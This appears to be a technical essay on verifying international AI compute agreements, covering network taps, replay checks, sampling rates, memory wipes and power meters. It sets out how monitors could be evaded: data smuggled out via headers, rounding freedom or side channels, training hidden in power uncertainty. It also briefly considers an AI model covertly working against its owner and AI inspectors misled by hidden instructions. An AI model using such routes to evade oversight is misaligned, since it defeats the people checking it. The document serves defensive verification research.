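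Cankaya also points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatched hash alone whether the cause was fraud or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If a cheat expects to pass off half its detected violations as malfunctions, the verifier has to detect 40% of violations to get the effect that detecting 20% would have without that excuse. But treating every error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. With 11,000 checks a day and one innocent failure per 100,000 checks, an honest state would have to explain about 40 failures a year. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure typical faults in advance and agree on an investigation procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

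### How many samples are enough

If the verifier checks a random share s of all workloads, a single violation escapes with probability 1 − s. If there are k violations, they all escape with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the verifier checks 0.1% of workloads, it catches a cheat who commits 100 violations with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For 5,000 violations, the probability is 99.3%. By the deterrence condition, the loss from being caught would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter the smaller cheat, but only slightly more than the gain to deter the larger one.

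The formula assumes that the samples are random, so the prover can't predict them or steer the verifier towards harmless work. It also assumes that the computers in the sealed room detect every violation they examine. If they detect only half, and miss the rest at random, the probabilities fall to about 5% and 92%. If the prover can always disguise its violations, more samples won't help. This is a danger for rules about how people use a model, because the screening software has to judge the purpose of a text. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors, but the text they examine could contain hidden instructions that mislead them.

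Checking 0.1% of requests would be a lot of work in a large data centre. Cankaya's example has 200,000 GPUs and handles about 17 billion requests a day, so the verifier would have to rerun 17 million of them. Cankaya therefore also calculates how many checks would rule out a given share of violations. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If 11,000 checks a day find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

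But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests. A state that made 10,000 forbidden requests on one day would have about a 0.6% chance of being caught by those 11,000 checks. If it made 10,000 every day for a year, the chance would rise to about 91%. Random sampling would probably catch large or persistent violations but miss small, brief ones. Cankaya does not say how much secret use would matter, and negotiators would have to decide this before they could choose a sampling rate.

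### The tap

The prover has good reason to distrust the tap, because the verifier relies on it and it reads everything in plaintext. Cankaya would build it from fixed circuits with no software, so an attacker would have no program to alter. Ideally, several devices from different supply chains would calculate the same hashes. Tapping a network is routine. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to capture traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network.

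The verifier worries that the prover could hide messages in the traffic. A state might secretly train a model in a monitored data centre, but the model would be of little use unless the state could smuggle it out. Recording the contents of the packets isn't enough to prevent smuggling, because each packet also has a header with addresses and other technical fields, some of which the sender can set freely.

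Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to combine the tap with an "active warden", a device that overwrites these fields. The new values have to be random, because outsiders could hijack a connection if they could predict them. But if either state chose the random values, it could hide a message in them. The two states therefore produce the values together:

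1. Each state's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and neither can change its choice.
3. The warden combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they are the same. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The result is random as long as one of the two devices is honest. Both states can also watch the warden's output to check that it used the agreed values.

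The number and order of packets can also carry messages. On a 100-gigabit-per-second link, up to 625,000 small packets can pass in 10 milliseconds, so the number sent could encode about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections could encode far more. To prevent this, the warden would hold the packets back, then send a fixed number for each connection in a fixed order. The prover could still send a little information by opening and closing connections.

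Cankaya and colleagues put the tap just inside the point where internet encryption ends. If the prover also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover has to keep the keys so that the computers in the sealed room can read the data later.

The taps also have to enclose the right group of machines. As Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a tap on a data centre's internal network can miss traffic that stays at a lower level of the network, such as traffic between two servers in the same rack. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a finished model on its own, so the taps only have to record what enters and leaves the group. Training needs a much larger enclosure or taps on the very fast links between the chips, and nobody has yet shown that such taps would work in realistic conditions.

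### The link to the verifier

The prover has to be sure that only hashes reach the verifier, and an optical splitter helps with this. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that the light from one divides between them. It has no electronics in which anyone could hide a program. The prover receives the same signal as the verifier and can compare every hash with its own calculation.

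A malicious tap could send correct hashes but hide data in their timing or in the wavelength of the light. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. This removes the hidden variations, but the prover could use the gateway to change the hashes. A second splitter after the gateway therefore returns a copy to the verifier's device for comparison. The tap also sends no timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits.

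Data must enter the sealed room over a one-way link. The transmitter has a laser but no receiver, and the machine at the other end has a receiver but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The prover also watches both sides of the isolator through splitters, so it would notice if a signal came back.

After the hashes leave the building, the prover might delete inconvenient ones before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign running summaries of all the hashes so far, which would reveal missing hashes. Where to put the verifier's receiver and who should guard it are still undecided.

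### The sealed room

The sealed room poses the greatest danger to the prover's secrets, because inside it a programmable computer controlled by the verifier handles model weights and customers' data. Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter. The room would contain at least three small clusters, including one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party. Only the controlled links would connect it to the outside. Since the room might need only three racks, the prover could afford to shield and guard it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

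The three clusters have to share as little hardware and code as possible, because a common flaw could make them all give the same false verdict. Buying from different companies doesn't rule out a common flaw, as TEE.fail showed.

Comparing the verdicts also creates a small leak. A hidden program in the verifier's cluster could look for signs of military work and deliberately give a wrong verdict if it finds any. The clusters would then disagree and nothing would leave the room, but the verifier would learn one bit from the lack of output. As a defence, Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a limit to the number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

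The limit would have to be very low. At ten faults a month and one bit per fault, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about 13 months. A program that could also choose which check to spoil would leak more. Picking one check out of 8,000 conveys about 13 bits, so ten faults could carry the whole key. The parties could reduce this leak by releasing verdicts in large batches without identifying the failed check, although investigators would eventually need to know which check failed.

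A longer-term alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing private data. The verifier would then not need a computer in the room. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce the 11,000 daily checks in the example above, though Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs. These proofs work with whole numbers, so they don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

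### The replay machines

Rerunning a large model quickly takes powerful AI chips, and the verifier may not be able to make its own. Cankaya would split the job between a fast machine that nobody has to trust, called the executor, and a small trusted one, called the instructor. The instructor gives the executor the question and the model but withholds the answer that the prover claims the model gave, so an attacker who has corrupted the executor can't simply make it copy that answer. The instructor then compares the executor's answer with the prover's.

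This only works if an honest rerun gives exactly the same result. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. The prover therefore has to record everything that affects the order, including the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was spread over the chips and how many requests each batch contained. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has built a program that reproduces the rounding of AI chips on other hardware, but it is a slow proof of concept.

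Small differences matter because a prover can hide data in them. If the replay machines tolerate slight mismatches, the prover can choose between answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take under three days to leak. This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the prover controls all the answers, but it is by far the largest leak the paper identifies. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Exact replay would close the larger leak, so whether the taps are useful at all may depend on a technical problem about rounding.

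### Signals that bypass the tap

A prover could also send data out by radio, sound or small changes in the power supply. The maximum rate of such a channel depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise around it:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

A radio channel with a bandwidth of one million hertz can carry about 1,400 bits a second even when the signal is only a thousandth as strong as the noise. So Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep the leak below thousands of bits a second than to stop it completely. The verifier can weaken the signal with enclosures and filters, or add noise with jammers. Cankaya would start with the channels that can carry the most data, using jammers for radio and filters for the power lines. Filters of the necessary quality are mostly assembled by hand in small numbers, so someone would have to design one that can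 be mass-produced.

A leak of 1,000 bits a second is far too slow to steal a large model's weights, but it would still let out over 300 megabytes a month, as much text as hundreds of books. A state could therefore run a secret model inside the data centre and send out only its answers, such as battle plans or computer code. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this danger and say that the tap needs to be combined with other checks on how the owner uses the chips. They place no limit on hidden messages going into the data centre, because customers' questions are too varied to control.

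One such check compares the work in the records with what the chips could have done, and another measures the electricity the chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on a single GPU in which a monitor of the second kind detected nearly all hidden training. However, the monitor could fail silently if the owner had trained a model while the monitor was being calibrated on normal work.

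### Filling the memory to erase hidden work

A secret training run has to store its unfinished model between sessions. The verifier can make this difficult with a memory challenge, which requires a machine to fill its entire memory with numbers. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time to reply. A machine that kept a hidden model in place of some of the numbers would have to recalculate them and would answer too late.

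The engineering company Amodo Design has tested the method on real hardware. The company's *Memory Wipes* explains that the machine generates the numbers itself from a short key, because sending enough data to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours. Each number is a hash of several earlier ones, so a cheat can't recalculate one without recalculating many others. The machine must reply within 1 millisecond, in which the processor in the test could calculate about 40,900 hashes. The engineers arranged the numbers so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

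The engineers first erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached disk. They then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. They estimate from these results that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. The disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. One rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. If inspectors ordered a wipe every month, the shorter procedure would take up 0.1% of the owner's computing time and the longer one over 3%.

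The test assumes that a cheater has no faster way to calculate hashes. Amodo Design uses different hash functions for the main processor and the GPU, so that neither can easily do the other's hashing, but a hidden special-purpose chip might still be fast enough. The time limit also doesn't prove that the numbers are in the right machine. By Cankaya's figures, a server can fetch data from its neighbour in one or two microseconds, hundreds of times faster than the limit requires. The defence is to fill all connected machines at the same moment or disconnect them from one another.

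Some memory will always be left unwiped, because the machine needs a basic operating system to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to reduce this remainder to less than 1 gibibyte, slightly more than a billion bytes. If that figure is per tray, 1,000 trays could together keep about a terabyte, enough to store a large model. The company also had to correct its first published results, which left out part of a security requirement when calculating how long a wipe takes.

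### From parts to a working system

Nobody has yet built the complete design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their tap in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit link it is meant to monitor. They point out that other researchers have built wardens that handle such links, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. That seems plausible for the individual parts, but a working demonstration would not show whether the splitters, gateways and comparisons still protect both sides when a skilled attacker targets all of them together.

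Amodo Design also tracks progress across the field. Its latest assessment, summarised in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, found significant progress on the algorithms for rerunning AI work. Amodo rated secure tap installation, replay server security, and physical security and audits as not on track. No red team had started trying to defeat the replay method.

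Lucid plans to begin closing this gap within 18 months, using two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. The institute will decide how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed. This is much better than letting a company test its own product. But Lucid's first version relies partly on trusted execution environments and records measurements of the network traffic instead of its contents, so it will test different assumptions from Cankaya's. Lucid says that the system will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000.

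## The network-tap design under outside review

No one has built the network-tap system yet, so critics can attack it only on paper. Cankaya published the design as a working draft to encourage such criticism. He states firm opinions in the hope that experts will correct them, and he includes six numbered boxes of questions for specialists. The draft appeared in June 2026 on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website and on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where anyone could comment.

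Cankaya calls the threat-model section "under-developed" and says it would benefit most from input from cybersecurity experts and people experienced in AI threat modelling. Other researchers consulted such people through interviews and workshops. Publishing an open draft is much cheaper, but specialists have to notice it and choose to reply.

### The questions and who could answer them

The second box contains three separate questions, so the table has eight rows. The specialities in the third column are suggestions.

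| Box | What Cankaya asks | Who could answer | What the public comments offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it too ambitious to record evidence of every piece of AI work? | AI engineers and treaty negotiators | One direct answer: yes, for now |
| 2 | How much secret AI work would matter? | Researchers who train large models | No estimate |
| 2 | What protects a chip against induced faults and similar attacks, if monitors can watch for abnormal behaviour? | Hardware-fault specialists | One remark about a different attack |
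| 2 | Which procedure for telling error from malice would satisfy both sides? | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspectors | Objections, but no procedure |
| 3 | Are the practical requirements right, such as low cost and constant physical monitoring? | Data-centre operators and physical-security specialists | A challenge to the cost of exact reruns |
| 4 | Should the tap stay too simple to recognise separate files? | Network engineers and circuit designers | No direct answer |
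| 5 | Can the parties account for everything that leaves the servers from what went in? | Network engineers and AI engineers | A debate about exact reruns |
| 6 | Where should the verifier's equipment be, and how can the parties protect the link to it? | Physical-security specialists | No answer |

### Can engineers repeat the work exactly?

The most technical exchange was about whether the exact reruns the design needs are practical. One commenter argued that they demand far more than the draft implies. The AI software, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and every custom program would have to behave identically each time, and chip vendors keep much of this code secret. Any update could break the match without anyone noticing. The owner would have to freeze its software or keep retesting it, which would slow honest work as much as forbidden work. Developers would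 then have a strong incentive to move serious work to chips that nobody monitors.

Cankaya replied that widely used software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. In his own tests, true randomness came only from operations in which parallel processes race to update the same number. He added that the code the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to run its V4 model is fully deterministic, and that developers want this because it makes training more stable. The commenter conceded the point for finished models. DeepSeek's choice is fairly good evidence that the drawbacks of determinism can be acceptable, although other companies' software may be harder to adapt.

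They still disagreed about training. Each training step starts from the numbers the previous step produced, so a verifier can't check a step without a saved copy of the model at that point. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that Cankaya reviewed in draft, explains that an audit would typically use the whole data centre to rerun everything since the last saved copy. If a training run used 10,000 chips and saved a copy every hour, one check could occupy all of them for an hour.

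The essay speculates that some newer training methods could make these checks smaller. These methods divide the chips into "islands" that work separately and exchange results only occasionally. With 100 islands, a verifier could rerun the work of one island on 100 chips. But the same methods would also help a state spread a secret training run over several sites.

Cankaya would begin with finished models and rely on audits of newly trained ones until engineers can verify training itself. The commenter replied that cheating would be hardest to tell from error in such audits.

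Another design might avoid needing an exact match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for smuggled data. A small rounding difference would presumably add a little to the estimated leak instead of counting as a failed check. The parties would still have to agree on how large a leak to tolerate.

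### Would false alarms give a cheater cover?

Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives a clear answer, but software that judges whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose will sometimes be wrong. A commenter therefore doubted Cankaya's claim that random sampling has to catch a covert adversary only once. The software might flag so many innocent requests that the prover could persuade the verifier to disregard the flags.

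Suppose a data centre handles one million pieces of work a day, the verifier checks 0.1% of them, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones it checks:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms a day

If the prover also makes 1,000 forbidden requests a day, on average one of them will be in the sample. Even if the software always recognises it, only about one alarm in 11 will be genuine, so a verifier that accused the prover after a single alarm would usually be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that a cheater would then not need to evade the samples, because it could keep its violations rare enough to look like part of the normal error rate and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms.

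The number of alarms could still expose the cheater eventually. Over 40 days, an honest state would have about 400 alarms, and chance alone would rarely change this by more than 40. The cheating state would have about 440. But the difference would be evidence of cheating only if the verifier knew the normal error rate very precisely. If the rate can rise from 1% to 1.1% because customers start asking different questions, the extra alarms have an innocent explanation. A prover might also try to inflate the error rate while the parties are measuring the normal rate. The defence is to measure it with test requests that both sides have chosen, and to repeat the measurement regularly.

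A second screening program could help considerably. If it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's, the ten false alarms a day fall to one every ten days. If it catches 90% of real violations, about nine in ten of the remaining alarms will be genuine. Making the mistakes unrelated is difficult, because two AI models trained on similar text may well misread the same requests.

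An agreement could avoid much of the problem by starting with a rule that only approved models may run, but that rule would not catch people using approved models for forbidden purposes.

### From an alarm to an accusation

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from a malfunction the attribution problem. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous evidence. Agreeing on the investigation procedure before any alarm matters because afterwards each side will want rules that favour it. For example, a guilty prover will want to disclose as little as possible, while a verifier looking for secrets will want every alarm to justify seeing more data.

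*If you can't trust then verify* suggests two ways to settle a disputed case. A neutral third party's computer could examine the data inside the sealed room and judge how serious the apparent violation is, or a team of people could study the data at the data centre. Neither suggestion specifies how much the investigators may see, how long they have, or what happens if they can't reach a conclusion.

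Cankaya considers these questions partly political and leaves them out of this version of the draft. A commenter objected that the problem is also technical, because the software's error rate limits what any investigation can establish, whoever runs it. This seems right when the only evidence is one suspicious text. A neutral panel would read the same ambiguous words as the software, so it would need other evidence, such as the customer's account records or interviews with the prover's staff.

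### Who controls the sampling

One commenter thought the design gave the prover too much control over the sampling method, the grouping of data into hashes, the permitted number of faults and the matching of hashes to pieces of work. The commenter suspected a prover could exploit this but couldn't say how.

The objection is mostly mistaken about sampling, because the verifier chooses which hashes to check, and both parties agree on the grouping and the number of faults. It is stronger about matching, because the prover writes the manifest that labels the hashes. *If you can't trust then verify* says the verifier may use the manifest to decide what to check. If the verifier spent 99% of its 11,000 daily checks on entries labelled as answers to customers, only 110 checks would cover everything else, and a prover could hide forbidden work by labelling it as a file transfer. The verifier can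 defend against this by choosing most samples at random from all the hashes.

### Training across several data centres

A commenter asked whether the design would have to forbid training across several data centres, because information sent between them might also go to chips that nobody monitors. The commenter suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at the other. A match would show that the data arrived unaltered, but not that nobody had copied it on the way.

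Cankaya agreed that training across sites was a difficult case, because the links carry enormous amounts of data and would be hard to secure. He expects larger data centres to make it unnecessary. If states insisted on it, he would put taps on many links and sample them at random, so that the prover couldn't predict which link the verifier would record or when.

His expectation is reasonable for companies, but Scher and Thiergart warned that a state might accept the extra cost of spreading its training over several sites. Another commenter raised the danger of data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya accepted that tracking chips is essential but considered it a separate, largely political problem.

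### Are coarse signals a better start?

One commenter answered the first question directly and thought detailed records were a good goal for the medium or long term but too much for now. The commenter would start with measurements that cloud companies already collect to run their data centres, and use them to classify work as training, inference (running a finished model) or "potentially training", with the last label leading to an inspection. The commenter disclosed a small interest in the answer, having applied to join a research project on detecting training from the traffic between chips.

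This position and Cankaya's case for detailed records concern different agreements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Power and network measurements could help enforce a ban on large training runs, but they can't reveal that someone is using an approved model for fraud.

Coarse signals would also produce false alarms. If the software monitored 1,000 groups of servers and wrongly flagged 5% each day, inspectors would have to visit 50 groups daily. Coarse signals still seem the better place to start for a first agreement that limits only training, provided a red team first tests them against an owner who disguises the work.

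### The AI system as the adversary

Both adversaries in the draft's threat model are groups of people. A commenter raised a third case, in which the prover follows the rules but the AI model itself works against its owner, and asked whether the draft covered it or left it to other defences. The published exchange contains no answer. Such a model could act through permitted channels, so its traffic would match the recorded hashes and a rerun would give the same answers. Deterrence might also fail, because it assumes an adversary that cares about what happens after it is caught, and an AI system may not. The stored records could still help investigators examine the model's behaviour afterwards, but preventing harm would require separate safeguards on what the model can do.

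### How well the open draft worked

The comments added at least two things to the threat model. The first was a hostile AI system, which Cankaya had not included. The second was how the screening software's error rate would undermine the claim that one detection is enough. He had discussed false alarms but hadn't worked out this consequence. The exchange on exact reruns was also useful because it narrowed a broad objection to a specific disagreement about training.

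Cankaya most wanted readers to test the threat model, the goals of verification, and whether two states can build a secure system from parts that only one of them trusts. The comments barely discuss the last question, although the design depends on it. No commenter examined the optical splitters, the one-way links or the sealed room in detail, or suggested how to power the equipment securely or how an alarm could reach the verifier if the computers disagreed.

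The one comment on sabotaged chips shows another weakness of the method. Cankaya cites a demonstration that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, so a chip with the right layout may not work as designed. A commenter thought that analysing the chip's random numbers would reveal this attack. That is doubtful, because a generator with too few possible secret values can still produce output that passes ordinary statistical tests. No hardware specialist corrected the comment in the thread, and a reader without that expertise might accept it.

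Few commenters mentioned their professional background, and none identified themselves as a weapons inspector or a specialist in hardware faults. People who know about secret state attacks would also find it hard to discuss them on a public forum. One commenter questioned the approach of posting bold claims for others to correct, arguing that language models have made it much easier to produce claims than to check them.

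Cankaya thanks Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and Jonathan Ng for feedback on version 0.1. Scher and Baker had already written major papers on AI verification, so they were well placed to criticise the plan but were not outsiders to the field. This earlier round of review is harder to judge because version 0.2 doesn't list what changed, so readers can't tell which weaknesses the three reviewers found.

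Publishing a list of changes with each version would solve that problem with little effort. To get answers to the neglected questions, researchers would probably have to approach specialists directly and pay them. Two specialists for each of the eight questions would make 16 people, slightly fewer than the 18 experts interviewed for RAND's six-layer plan.

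## Building a threat model step by step: a power meter at a declared data centre

Specialists give more useful answers to precise questions, and writing a threat model is a good way to find those questions. In this section's invented example, a state declares a data centre with 1,000 AI servers, each with eight accelerators (AI chips) and a power draw of about 10 kilowatts (kW). A foreign verifier installs a power meter to check that the servers do only their declared work. The 10 kW figure is realistic, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 10.4 kW for every eight.

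### Decide which violation matters

The servers draw 10 MW in total, so a meter with a 1% error could miss 100 kW. That is enough to run ten servers containing 80 accelerators. Whether this matters depends on the rule the meter is used to enforce.

Suppose the rule forbids undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of its peak speed, ten hidden servers would need:

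10²⁵ ÷ (80 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or almost ten years

A faster run needs more servers and is easier to see on the meter.

| Length of the forbidden run | Servers needed | Power | Share of the declared 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10 | 0.1 MW | 1% |
| One year | 100 | 1 MW | 10% |
| Three months | 400 | 4 MW | 40% |

A model that takes ten years to train would be obsolete before it was finished, so the verifier can accept a 1% error under this rule. For the rest of the example, the parties agree that the verifier must catch any run that could finish within three months.

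Other rules would lead to a different decision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, sets a threshold of 16 H100s, which is only two servers, or 0.2% of the site's power. Ten servers would matter a great deal under a rule about how people use models, because they could produce almost 14 billion tokens a day at the 2,000 tokens a second that Cankaya assumes for each chip.

The kind of error matters too. Random errors average out over many readings, but if the meter always reads 1% low, a year of readings will also be 1% low.

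### List the parties and follow a reading

The verifier needs a true record of the power the servers use. The prover needs an uninterrupted supply and wants to keep its work and schedule secret. The meter's manufacturer, the electricity company and the maintenance contractors also matter, because each could help one side cheat. The prover in this example is an OC5 state that owns the building and wants to avoid being caught.

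The next step is to draw the path of a reading:

1. Power reaches the servers from the grid, or from the site's own batteries and backup generators.
2. Sensors on the cables to the server halls measure current and voltage.
3. The meter calculates the power, then numbers and signs each reading.
4. The readings leave through the prover's gateway, where the prover can check them for hidden data.
5. The verifier compares the readings with the declared work.

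The verifier trusts what happens inside the meter's sealed case. It doesn't trust the power supply or the gateway, which the prover controls. The prover trusts its own gateway but not the meter. The drawing also shows that the sensors are a weak point, because they are outside the case and the seal doesn't protect them.

The position of the sensors is also a choice. Sensors at the site's main power entrance would also measure the cooling equipment. If that equipment normally used 2 MW, the prover could offset the power used by ten hidden servers by cutting the equipment's consumption by 5%.

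### Look for threats to each part

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999 to help the company's engineers find threats to their products. An analyst checks each part of the drawing for all six, and the table gives one result for each.

| Threat | What could happen here | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) | Another device sends readings in the meter's name. | Each meter has its own key, and inspectors challenge the meter on site. |
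| Tampering | The prover alters a sensor so that it reads low. | Seals cover the sensors and their cables, and a second meter checks the first. |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | The prover says that an incriminating reading is false. | Both sides keep the signed, numbered readings. |
| Information disclosure | The verifier works out the prover's schedule from the readings. | The meter reports only what the parties agreed, at fixed times. |
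| Denial of service | The meter goes silent and the prover blames a fault. | The site has a spare meter, and inspectors may visit within an agreed time. |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have) | Someone who may only read the meter changes its settings. | Changes require both parties to be present. |

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) shows how to turn such an entry into a test. The researchers examined a module that passes requests to other parts of an open-source AI accelerator. Their threat model, written with help from language models, included a missing check on who sent a request, which could allow tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. In a simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests, and the researchers saw 30 of them reach other parts of the chip. They claim only that this module makes no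 check of its own, since another part of a complete chip might block the requests first.

STRIDE works well for devices and messages, but it can miss an attack that doesn't interfere with either. For example, if hidden servers run on a generator, the meter's readings will be misleading even if the meter is genuine, untouched and accurate.

### Work backwards from the violation

An attack tree can fill this gap because it starts from what the attacker wants. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, lists the ways to achieve it underneath, and divides each way into smaller steps. A branch may need only one of its steps to succeed, or all of them. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. It resembles the fault trees that engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study how a missile's launch system might fail.

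Here the goal is to complete a three-month training run without an alarm. Any one of these branches is enough:

* Power the hidden servers from a source that the meter doesn't measure.
* Make the readings too low. The prover needs only one of these:
  * to interfere with the sensors
  * to replace the meter with a copy that has its key
* Hide the training within the energy that the declared work could plausibly use. The prover needs both of these:
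  * declared work that uses less energy than the verifier allows for
  * enough spare time on the servers

If a branch needs every step, its cost is the sum of the costs of the steps. If the attacker can choose between options, the cost is that of the cheapest one. Better seals therefore don't raise the cost of cheating if another branch is already cheaper.

The first branch is realistic because most data centres have backup generators. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively straightforward to avoid power monitoring by generating electricity off the grid. They also suggest that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators could make such equipment look normal. But at roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, generating 4 MW would take about 24,000 litres a day, most of a tanker lorry's load. Cameras at the gate and fuel records would probably reveal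 these deliveries, but not gas supplied through an existing pipeline. The best defence is to put the sensors after the generators' connection, so that they measure the generators' power too.

### What a perfect meter would miss

The third branch is the most worrying because the prover doesn't have to touch the meter or bring in fuel. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a perfect meter and calculates how much hidden work such a meter would not rule out.

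The difficulty is in converting energy into operations. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier can't see those numbers, so it has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work actually needs only the lower figure, the prover can spend the difference on hidden work:

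hidden share = declared share × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ energy per hidden operation + allowance for idle power

Both shares are fractions of the chip's peak capacity. When the researchers ran part of a real language model, it took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds about 0.05. If the declared work takes up 80% of the capacity, the result is:

0.8 × 1.09 ÷ 2.53 + 0.05 = 0.40

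The three-month training run needs only 16% of the site's peak capacity, because it uses 40% of the servers at 40% of their peak speed. It could therefore fit within the uncertainty, even with a perfect meter.

The 40% is a ceiling, because the formula assumes that the prover has every advantage at once. The ceiling would be lower for training, which normally needs more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones used by the language model in the measurement. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and don't extend the formula to a whole data centre. But in one of their experiments, a cheating run did hide work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run, although the hidden work was simple 8-bit arithmetic.

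The verifier could lower the ceiling by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware to measure how much energy it needs, but not by using a more accurate meter. For the same language-model work, rerunning lowers the ceiling to about 7%, and a better estimate of idle power lowers it to about 6%. This would rule out the three-month run but not a one-year run, which needs only 4%. Rerunning works only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready to use.

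### Looking for the rhythm of training

Large training runs alternate, about once a second, between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls. A verifier could look for this rhythm instead of measuring total energy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests the idea on simulated data centres. In five-minute recordings, its method detected at least 96% of training runs whose owner did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An electricity meter that reports every 15 minutes could not detect the rhythm, however accurate it was.

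A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. The researchers therefore combined a whole day's recordings, which reduced the rate to about 0.1% per day. The best disguise they tried, which varied the amount of work in each step, still escaped detection in 13% of runs. But in a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, which would stretch a three-month run to almost six months.

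Other work, such as running a finished model on large batches of data, can have a regular rhythm, so an alarm is a reason to investigate rather than proof of training. A battery could hide the rhythm completely by charging and discharging in step with the training, although it couldn't hide the total energy. The defence is a second meter between the battery and the servers.

The verifier could also measure much closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%. Training hidden among ordinary inference was the hardest to detect. Without having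 been trained on this disguise, the software detected between 48% and 88% of cases, depending on the model, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for a brief dip in power. Covering the example site would take 8,000 probes, and inspectors would have to protect every one.

### Write down what has to be true

An assumption register lists everything the system depends on. Each entry needs a test that could prove it wrong and the name of someone who can run the test.

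| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Who could refute it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power for the servers passes the sensors. | Hidden servers run without appearing in the readings. | Electrical engineers and data-centre operators | Trace the cables, then cut the metered supply during planned maintenance and see what keeps running. |
| The meter is accurate to within 1%. | The reading could conceal more than ten servers. | Metering engineers | Compare it with a reference meter at times the prover can't predict. |
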